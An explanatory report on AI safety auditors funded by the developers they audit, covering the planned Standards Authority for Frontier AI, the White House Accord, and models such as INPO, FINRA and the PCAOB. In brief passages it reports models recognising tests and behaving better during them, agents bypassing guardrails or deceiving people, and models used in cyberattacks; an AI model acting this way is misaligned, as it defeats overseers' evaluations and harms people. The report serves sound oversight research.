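# AI safety auditors funded by the developers they audit: mandate, money, control, staff and access

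## What a safety auditor paid for by AI developers is

A member-funded auditor is a body that several AI developers jointly fund to check the safety practices of each of them. A developer here is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The body's members are the developers that fund it and accept its rules. Brokerage firms in the United States have long paid for a watchdog of this type, but in AI the idea is still mostly a proposal. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a version of it in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Two months later, journalists reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to found one.

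In the same year, developers disclosed that their own models had taken part in cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reports those disclosures and notes that the US government had cancelled earlier requirements for developers to share safety test results with it.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and standard-setting

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator gives the model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested how capable OpenAI's model Astra was in biology before its public release in September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the case and the method's limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make such results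 informative outside the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them.

An audit is a check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, and it draws on evidence that the public cannot see. Suppose a developer claims that only forty employees can copy the files that make up its newest model. An auditor would pull the access records, count the accounts with that permission and ask about any surplus. Nobody has to put a single question to the model. (NPR treats a review of a company's safety protocols as one more kind of evaluation. The narrower usage here keeps tests of models apart from checks on companies.)

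Certification is a formal statement that a firm, a person or a product meets a standard, so that outsiders can rely on it without checking the evidence themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that one job of the body the three companies are planning would be to certify outside auditors. The body would therefore decide who is fit to inspect a developer.

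Standard-setting means writing the rules. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a standard that lists minimum conditions for their work and includes questions about conflicts of interest. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five days for Astra, reduced the scope of its assessment, and got four. The standard allowed SecureBio to state the exact shortfall but gave it no way to get the other 16 days.

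A member-funded auditor's main job is to audit its members. It needs checkable rules to audit them against, so it has to write standards or adopt someone else's. It does not need to offer certification, and it can run evaluations with its own staff or buy them from others.

### Other ways to pay for scrutiny

The most common alternative is for one developer to engage one assessor. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced such a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies under a separate business relationship, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. In such arrangements, the developer picks the assessor, can replace it, and largely decides how long the work can take. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research,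 which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

An evaluator can also refuse the developers' money and rely on donations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of products whose computing costs it would otherwise have to cover. But METR works with unreleased models, which only the developers can supply. For one project, it disclosed that this access and the free use gave it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", and that some of the project's staff had close personal relationships with people at those companies. Giving up the fee therefore removes only part of the dependence, because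 a developer that has promised the evaluator nothing can end its access at any time.

A government inspectorate has legal powers. On 10 November 2026, Australia's government announced that it would legislate for one that could impose "significant penalties". Developers operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. This is still a proposal, and the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came without draft legislation, a starting date or thresholds for who would be covered. Public funding alone does not make a body an inspectorate. Britain funds the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, but its staff write in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they are "not seeking to mandate requirements"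 for developers.

A member-funded auditor falls somewhere between an auditor hired by a single client and an inspectorate. No single member can dismiss it, at least if the members have fixed their payments in advance. Because it sees inside several companies, it can tell whether what one firm offers as an excuse is normal practice in the industry. But it lacks an inspectorate's power to compel, so developers can decline to join and members can presumably leave.

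### One requirement followed to its end

An example shows where a paying member could interfere. Suppose the body requires members to log every action that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own by using software) take on the open internet during training and testing, and to have a person review every automatic alert within 24 hours.

Members could begin to interfere while the rules are being drafted. The drafters have to consult the members' engineers, who know firsthand how training runs work. A member might suggest replacing "every action" with "every significant action", and "within 24 hours" with "promptly". Both edits sound reasonable, but the second removes the deadline, so no auditor can show that anyone broke the rule.

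Suppose the original wording survives and the auditor now needs access. It asks for the full list of last quarter's 4,000 alerts to draw 200 at random. The member could offer 200 alerts it picked itself, leave out runs it classes as research, or hand over the complete list three days before the report is due.

The auditor gets its random sample and finds that staff reviewed 170 alerts on time and 30 late. The requirement allows no exceptions, so the auditor's draft finding, its written conclusion, is "not met". The member reads the draft to correct errors of fact and shows that six of the late alerts were duplicates, which reduces the number to 24. This is a proper use of the right to comment. But when the member then argues that the finding should be "met, with observations" because those 24 alerts concerned trivial matters, it is asking the auditor to change the rule after the fact.

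Next, the member objects to publication on the grounds that the report would show attackers which activity isn't monitored. This may well be true of some paragraphs, and the auditor can cut those and still publish the verdict. If the auditor concedes more, it publishes only a combined figure for all members, and readers can't tell which company failed.

When a member fails an audit, the body gives it 60 days to comply, after which it can suspend the member or notify a public authority. If the other members vote on this, each knows that it will later be in the same position. And if three members share the costs equally, the one that failed can threaten to leave and withdraw a third of the budget.

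A member needs to succeed at only one of these points to make the requirement ineffective, and it has a legitimate reason to take part in most of them. Even without a threat, managers who foresee a difficult budget round can choose a gentler requirement at the outset. The later steps can then all be followed correctly and leave no record of what happened.

### The case for joint funding and the objection to it

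One argument for industry funding is that expertise is scarce. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do evaluations. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, thinks that people who know enough to assess a developer will probably have encountered the developers during their careers. Hassabis expects most of the funding to come from industry because such experts and the computing power for large tests are expensive.

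Hassabis also wants the tests revised perhaps every quarter, which few legislatures could manage. Fairness is another reason for developers, rather than taxpayers, to pay for the checking, since developers create the risk and earn the revenue. The US government already has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports concerns among industry insiders that it lacks the expertise and funding to examine the newest systems properly. Those insiders are not neutral, and a government could fix the weakness by spending more.

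These arguments all support making developers pay for the auditor more strongly than they support letting developers govern it. A state could collect the same money from the companies and give it to an inspectorate, or to a private body under public supervision, which would then have much the same experts and computers. Speed is a partial exception, because companies can agree among themselves before any law exists.

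The central objection is that the auditor is paid by the developers it audits. Pooling the money helps prevent a single developer from punishing the auditor for an unwelcome finding, but it does not address interests that all the members share. Every member in the example above would prefer "promptly" to "within 24 hours", and a body whose whole income comes from them has little reason to insist on the stricter wording. The end state, in which the overseer serves the interests of those it oversees, is usually called capture.

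Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian competitor outside the body, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate". Senator Bernie Sanders rejects voluntary industry standards and wants binding international rules. David Robinson, until recently a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that a different voluntary scheme was "no substitute for hard law". His worry about laboratories that police themselves applies here too.

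The strength of the objection depends on the alternative. A member-funded auditor compares poorly with an inspectorate that has money, staff and legal powers. But most countries have no such inspectorate, and SecureBio's four days with Astra are typical of the access outside evaluators get without one.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In a proposal published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis called for the United States to establish a standards body, either as a public-private partnership under federal oversight or as a self-regulatory organisation (an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members). His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage firms it polices and supervised by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives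 of open-source AI.

The body would choose standard benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer had released it openly. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. Once the procedure had been shown to work, a model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk areas, as well as attempts by AI agents to bypass safety guardrails or deceive people. Developers would initially help design the tests. Later, the body would build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could tune a model to them. Hassabis also foresees that the body might coordinate a slowdown in development.

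Most of this is evaluation, with certification to follow. An auditor would want to check company practices such as internal cybersecurity and the vetting of key staff, but Hassabis says only that developers should "be encouraged" to do these well.

Demis Hassabis spoke of "months" and hoped to see the body at work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead favoured a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from its first day, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. The White House seemed receptive to the FINRA idea for a while. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recounts that, three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a proposal based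 on the idea that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, by Stan's account. 李's fuller account in Chinese, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, connects the failure with public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. It adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The three companies already had a working group, which had been meeting since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the leading laboratories must create a standards body even without the government's backing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Google and Anthropic.

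All further details come from unnamed people who spoke to one publication. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed "without government oversight" and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan, who retold the story for The Next Web, noted that the outlet had not independently verified it. No launch announcement from the three companies had come to light by the end of November 2026.

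According to these sources SAFA would:

- support tests by third parties before a developer deploys a model;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out what the developers' existing voluntary promises oblige them to do;
- accredit independent audit firms and individual auditors;
- set the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted to add tests to those CAISI already runs, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. The membership rules were also undecided. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta and many open-source developers, though a model of theirs that later crossed the threshold might be covered. Stan reports that the enforcement powers remained undefined, and 李 gives no budget or formula for sharing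 costs.

Candidates discussed for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. ETV Bharat reports that the companies were already approaching Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 cautions that the planners had not contacted everyone on the list. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, doubted that a new organisation would solve much. The person said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation.

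The reported plan has no federal overseer and does not mention a compulsory pass before release, both of which Hassabis described in July. Based on the functions listed, SAFA would set standards and certify auditors, and might never audit a developer itself. Much would then depend on who hires the auditors it accredits. If each developer picks and pays its own, the arrangement would be the same as the Accenture one except that the auditors would be licensed, and only the licensing would be jointly funded.

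### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

Five days after The Information's report, President Trump and six companies signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. The accord is voluntary and 308 words long.

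The signatories commit their companies to four layers of control. The first is internal controls on the models, and the second is an internal team that verifies that those controls work. The third is external. Each company is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces this wording. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the internal and external auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

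The third layer is an audit by the definition used here because it examines whether a company's safeguards work. But the clause contains no test of independence and no rule about who pays. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain from a stricter rule, but the gap is evident from the clause itself.

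The companies also agree to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes this as possibly the most important part, since it may give rivals some protection under antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

Zuckerberg and Huang, whose opposition had reportedly helped to stall the draft order, could both sign this text. It starts from the premise that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to the position Meta had taken against a joint body. A company can meet the third commitment by hiring an assessor of its choice, and none of the six has to join SAFA or pay for it. If SAFA starts accrediting auditors, its list could provide the test of independence that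 the clause lacks, but only for companies that choose to hire from it.

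## Existing bodies to copy and how each is governed

Hassabis proposed copying FINRA, but other industries have organized private oversight quite differently. Nuclear utilities inspect one another through an institute they govern. Audit firms answer to a board they do not elect and hardly fund. Manufacturers and shipowners choose an inspector from several competing firms and pay it by the job. A designer can compare these arrangements by who pays and by what formula, who appoints the board, who inspects, whether a firm can stay out, what happens to a firm that fails inspection, and which public authority backs the body.

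### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting government rules would not guarantee safety, and that the industry also had to set and police standards of its own. Before the year was out the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit corporation based in Atlanta. INPO describes its own governance in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.)

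INPO has 22 members and an operating budget of about $110 million, most of it from dues. If dues covered everything, the average member would pay $5 million a year. The board approves the dues annually and divides them among members according to how many plant sites and reactors each has. Members have little to dispute about their shares because these counts are easy to verify, and a bad evaluation does not change what a member owes. The total amount of dues is less secure, since the directors who approve it run the companies that pay it.

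Apart from INPO's own chief executive, the directors are all chief executives of member companies. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes a board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents, elected each year by the members. An advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders, including scientists, educators and business executives, reviews the institute's work but can only advise. Formally, the members control INPO completely, but Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* found that the board rarely overruled the staff in INPO's first fifteen years. The explanation, as the title suggests, is that an accident at one plant would hurt every owner of a nuclear plant, so each has a reason to want the others inspected strictly.

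INPO's inspectors include both permanent staff and people from the industry. It has about 305 permanent employees. Utilities lend it others for 18 to 24 months at a time, and together with foreign liaison engineers, these make up roughly a third of its technical staff. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) puts the number on loan at about 60. Members also send operators and engineers from other plants for single visits, an estimated 650 people in 2025.

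As INPO described the procedure in 2007, a team of 15 to 20 people visited each plant about every two years. They watched control-room crews work through simulated events and reviewed maintenance, engineering, chemistry, radiation protection and training. At the end, the utility's chief executive heard the plant's grade in private. Grades ran from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of nuclear safety). By 2007, no plant had received a 5 for over a decade. Grading grew out of a 1983 workshop where INPO gave each chief executive a set of indicators for his plants, after which executives wanted to know more exactly where they stood.

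INPO's members may not share its reports with outsiders. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they know their words will stay private. A review the industry commissioned in 1985 recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the utilities rejected the idea. An exception to the confidentiality rule is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, which receives the reports and checks them for anything that affects whether it can insure a plant. INPO says its evaluations influence members' premiums, so a poor result can cost a utility money even though INPO has no power to fine it.

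INPO's own sanctions start with its chief executive going to the member's chief executive, then to the member's board if necessary. As a last step, he or she can have the membership suspended. In 2007 INPO reported that it had never needed to suspend a member, and that a suspended utility would struggle to get insurance. It has used the earlier steps, most famously over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where the owner eventually replaced managers.

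A separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board, not INPO's staff or directors, decides whether to accredit a plant's training programmes, and it can put them on probation. INPO's staff prepare each case for a panel of five, which makes the decision. No more than two panel members come from utilities, and the NRC nominates some of the pool of potential members. An AI safety auditor could adopt this arrangement without copying the rest of INPO's structure.

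The NRC serves as a backstop to INPO because it can penalise a plant or order it to shut down. It checks compliance with federal rules, whereas INPO measures plants against standards that often go further. NRC employees may watch INPO evaluations if the member agrees. If INPO finds a violation that the law requires a utility to report, it tells the utility, and must make sure that the report reaches the NRC if the utility does nothing. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Before his appointment, Nieh was an executive at a nuclear utility, which had lent him to INPO from June 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

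No law requires utilities to join INPO, but every American utility with a nuclear plant has. Companies developing new reactors are more hesitant. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit, because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thinks newcomers see INPO as more red tape because they have not experienced its benefits. The utilities that joined had lived through Three Mile Island or inherited plants from that era, so voluntary membership may not remain universal as new companies enter the industry.

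It is hard to say how much INPO has improved safety. In the early 1980s, by its own figures, the typical plant ran at 63 percent of capacity and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median was above 91 percent, and most plants went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. But utilities had other reasons to improve, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and a plant earns its owner more money when it runs without interruption. Camacho mentions 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to INPO's work. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time. INPO had every plant study the case and called it a defining moment for the industry.

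### FINRA

Brokers in the United States have overseen one another for longer than nuclear utilities have. In 1938 Congress allowed them to form associations supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and one registered the following year. In 2007 it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed member firms to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which now oversees more than 3,000 firms.

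FINRA membership is compulsory in practice, because the Securities Exchange Act requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to general brokers. A firm that leaves or loses its membership has to give up most of its business. By contrast, a utility could resign from INPO and go on generating electricity as long as it kept its NRC licence and found insurance.

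Each FINRA member firm pays a share of its gross revenue, at rates that vary by revenue band, plus an amount for each registered representative and a small fee on many sales of securities. It pays separately for services such as registering staff. Because so many firms pay, losing any one of them wouldn't affect the budget much. FINRA also collects fines, which could tempt an overseer to find fault for profit, and it has committed not to consider them when setting staff pay.

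FINRA's by-laws require the public governors on its board to outnumber those from the industry. Member firms elect only seven governors, with small firms choosing three, medium-sized firms one and large firms three. The chief executive holds one seat, and the board fills the rest. The industry therefore cannot outvote the public governors, and the largest firms cannot take all the elected seats. These rules do not guarantee that the public governors will be well informed or stubborn, and those governors depend on their fellow board members for their seats.

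FINRA's own employees examine each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Penalties include fines, suspension, a ban on an individual, and expulsion of a firm. A hearing panel decides contested cases, and a firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

The SEC also has to approve most new FINRA rules after publishing them for comment, and it can change existing rules on its own initiative. Fee changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. Congress requires its audit arm, the Government Accountability Office, to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. In 2021 that office concluded that the SEC could do more to meet its own goals.

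A lawsuit has since narrowed FINRA's power to expel. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, for charging improper fees and misusing customers' assets, and told it to stop. Alpine appealed. While the appeal was pending, FINRA alleged that the firm had violated the order to stop more than 35,000 times and opened a fast-track case, in which an expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed it. Alpine argued in court that a private body could not have such power.

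In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington partly agreed. It held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that the Constitution forbids a private organisation to expel a firm under federal law without prior government review. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could correct any mistake. The court therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out, but it let the hearing continue. The ruling was preliminary and did not strike down FINRA itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

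The court objected to expulsion from FINRA because the law had made membership a condition of doing business. A voluntary FINRA-style body for AI could expel a developer without raising that problem, but the developer could keep selling its models. If Congress later made membership compulsory, as Hassabis envisages for the testing stage, a public agency would probably have to review the body's harshest penalties before they took effect.

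### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress created it in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions in consulting fees from the company.

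The accounting profession already had a system of peer review, in which one firm examined another's quality controls. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean report, which Andersen made public in January 2002, a month after Enron had filed for bankruptcy. The review missed Andersen's audit failure at Enron, though it was the kind of peer inspection that nuclear utilities regard as their great strength. The accounting firms were few and large, each expected the others to review it in turn, and if one failed, the others could gain its clients.

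Congress replaced peer review of listed companies' auditors with full-time inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the board's five members after consulting the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary. Exactly two of the five must be, or have been, certified public accountants, which gives the board accounting expertise without an accountant majority. Members work full-time and may not take a share of an accounting firm's profits.

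The money comes mainly from an annual levy on listed companies in proportion to their market value, and on brokers in proportion to their capital. The SEC approves the budget and the levy each year. Audit firms pay registration and annual fees, but these are a small part of the total, so a firm that dislikes an inspection cannot respond by cutting the inspector's budget. Fines fund scholarships for accounting students, which removes another motive for distorting a finding.

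A firm must register with the PCAOB to audit a listed company in the United States. The board's staff inspect the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. They pick some of a firm's engagements and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion, without repeating the whole audit. The PCAOB can fine a firm, bar an individual or cancel a registration, and the SEC can review these decisions.

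There is some evidence that PCAOB inspections change how auditors behave. Some countries let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States, while others long refused. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in the two groups of countries. Those the PCAOB could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more often doubted that a client would survive. Countries that refuse inspections also differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment, but it is stronger than an industry's improving averages.

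The levy protects the PCAOB from audit firms but not from politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The plan failed in the Senate, where the parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The PCAOB's chair left in July 2025 at the SEC's request, and early in 2026 the SEC installed a new chair and three other new members. The SEC also approved a smaller budget for the PCAOB. Two earlier SEC chairs had also replaced most of the board, in 2018 and 2021.

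The PCAOB inspects different companies from the ones that fund it, a distinction that is easy to overlook when applying its design to AI. A levy on developers would reproduce this arrangement quite closely if the AI body licensed and inspected the auditors that developers hire. If the body audited developers itself, the same levy would mean that it was funded by the companies it inspects.

### Inspectors that compete for clients

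In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and Koivula and Tlaie trace the first TÜV (*Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association) to it. Early associations resembled INPO because the owners of dangerous equipment jointly paid engineers to examine it. Today's TÜV groups are large commercial companies that compete with one another and with rivals such as DEKRA. Registered associations descended from the boiler clubs still wholly or mostly own the biggest groups, and the owners and employees together choose the supervisory boards.

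Some inspectors are paid by the client for each job. A maker of medical implants, for example, must obtain a certificate for its riskier products before selling them in the European Union. It may choose any inspection company that a member state has approved for that type of product. The inspector's own employees examine the design documents and the factory. The inspector can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate, which closes the EU market to the product, and national authorities can withdraw the inspector's approval.

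The French company Poly Implant Prothèse exposed the weakness of this model by filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland was certifying its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits and did not test the implants, and French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that such inspectors had been under no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read a manufacturer's business records unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. TÜV Rheinland had mostly done what its mandate required, but the mandate was too narrow to catch a client that lied. The European Union has since made unannounced visits obligatory.

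Classification societies do similar work for ships. Lloyd's Register descends from a register of ships first printed in 1764. Marine insurers who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London paid for it because they would lose money in a wreck and wanted to know which vessels were sound. Shipowners later became the clients, and they and shipyards now pay for the surveys. Foundations own some societies, and others are non-profit corporations whose committees include shipowners, builders and insurers.

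A classification society writes technical rules, has its surveyors check a ship during construction and at regular intervals afterwards, and keeps it "in class" as long as it complies. A shipowner can choose among societies but can hardly do without one, because insurers usually require class and many of the states that register ships delegate legally required safety inspections to the societies. A ship that loses class may therefore lose both its insurance and its right to trade. Officials in the ports a ship visits can also board and detain it, and publish which society had passed it.

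Because classification societies compete, an owner facing an expensive repair can take the ship to a more lenient one. The tanker *Erika* had changed societies in 1998, the year before it broke up off Brittany and polluted the coast. French courts later held the second society, RINA, partly liable. The leading societies have an agreement to prevent such moves, which requires the new society to obtain the ship's records from the old one and the owner to deal with overdue surveys and repairs first. Two AI assessors could adopt the same rule now if developers agreed to let them exchange files.

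Koivula and Tlaie treat the TÜV's success as a guide for AI, but they recommend something closer to the early boiler club. AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Under the White House Accord, a developer picks its own auditor, as a TÜV client does, but unlike with the TÜV, no state approves the auditors or bars a model that fails from the market.

### Nine other auditing regimes

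A broader comparison comes from Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a paper for the 2024 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They wanted to know when governments audit an industry themselves and when they leave the work to private firms. Their nine cases cover:

- the certification of aircraft;
- the authorisation of radio devices;
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, at government contractors and in the electricity grid;
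- large online platforms;
- the annual reports of listed companies;
- the monitoring of risk in financial securities;
- the approval of medical software.

The cases do not include INPO, the TÜV groups or classification societies. The nuclear case concerns only cybersecurity, where public inspectors make the judgements. The annual reports case covers the PCAOB's field, where private firms do most of the auditing under public oversight.

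For each case, Stein and colleagues rated the severity and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims, the sensitivity of the information, the public's concern, the rarity of the necessary skills, and the concentration of the industry. They compared these ratings with how much of the auditing a public body did. Governments tended to do more where the risks were grave and poorly understood, where checking was costly and intrusive, and where a few firms dominated. They did much of the auditing in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. They did much less for radio devices, because there are too many models for any agency to test them all and a faulty one does comparatively little harm.

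They derive a three-step procedure from this pattern. The designer first asks how critical the audit is. Auditors chosen by the company under audit are acceptable only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. The designer then asks who has, or could efficiently build up, the staff, skills and access that the work requires, and finally chooses an auditor to match those answers.

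Under this procedure, public bodies or experts they appoint should test AI models for the most serious risks when the tests require access to a model's inner workings or other sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could audit company governance, carry out most security audits, and run standard tests that need only an ordinary user's access. Stein and colleagues think a public body might keep up with the volume of work because there are so few leading developers, although in a jurisdiction the size of the United States it could need hundreds of staff.

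This is useful guidance on which tasks to give a member-funded auditor, and it counts against giving such a body the most dangerous tests. But the evidence is weaker than the procedure suggests, because the paper describes what governments do without measuring whether it works. It assumes that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk. Some of the ratings are also crude. The paper measures public concern by the number of Google News results and the rarity of skills by market salaries. The scheme also has no category for an auditor that several developers fund together. Its four types are public bodies, auditors appointed by public bodies, auditors chosen by the audited company, and internal auditors. A jointly funded body could resemble the second or third type, depending on who appoints its board.

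### What each model needs and what AI can supply

The models compare as follows.

| | INPO | FINRA | PCAOB | TÜV groups | Classification societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Members, by number of sites and reactors | Member brokers, by revenue, staff and trading | Listed companies by market value, brokers by capital | The client, per job | Shipowners and shipyards, per survey |
| **Who appoints the board** | Members, who elect their own chief executives | Firms elect seven governors, and the board fills most other seats; public governors outnumber industry's | The SEC | The owners, largely associations, and employees | Varies; often a foundation or a committee of users |
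| **Who inspects** | Own staff, staff on loan and visiting peers | Own staff | Own staff | Own staff | Own surveyors |
| **Can a firm stay out?** | Yes, but no nuclear utility has | No, if it deals with the public | No, if it audits listed companies | Often it can choose only the inspector | In practice it can choose only the society |
| **Heaviest sanction** | Suspension of membership | Expulsion | Loss of registration | Loss of the certificate | Loss of class |
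| **Public authority** | NRC | SEC | SEC | National authorities that approve inspectors | States of registration and port states |

The most obvious difference between these bodies and one for AI is the number of members. INPO can send a utility inspectors from 21 other members, and FINRA could lose one firm's fees with little effect. Losing a member would be harder on a body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If it copied INPO's peer inspections, every team visiting Anthropic would have to come from Google and OpenAI, and both would expect a visit in return. Large accounting firms used to review one another under similar conditions. Having few members does make agreement easier and, as Stein and colleagues rightly note, keeps the volume of audits manageable, but neither advantage makes the auditor independent.

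INPO also depends on an accident at one member harming the others. Jeff Place, its executive vice president for industry strategy, told Camacho that the whole industry is at risk if the nuclear community does not come together. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to give up nuclear power and stalled new construction in the United States. AI developers share this exposure only in part. A catastrophe caused by one model could bring harsh rules for all of them, but after a smaller failure many customers could switch to a competitor. The cyberattacks that developers disclosed in 2026 did not lead to a shutdown or a licensing law in the United States. Developers may still come to see their fates as linked, but it is risky to choose a design that depends on this from the start.

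Rivalry also makes secrecy harder. INPO's members promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, which is an easy promise to keep because many of them sell electricity in different regions. Even so, according to INPO's account in the NRC report, American export controls increasingly limit what it can share with operators abroad. An engineer from one AI developer who spent two weeks inside another could learn which training methods work, and could hardly forget them afterwards. FINRA and the PCAOB, which also oversee competitors, use permanent staff. An AI body could do the same at once, because this needs no statute.

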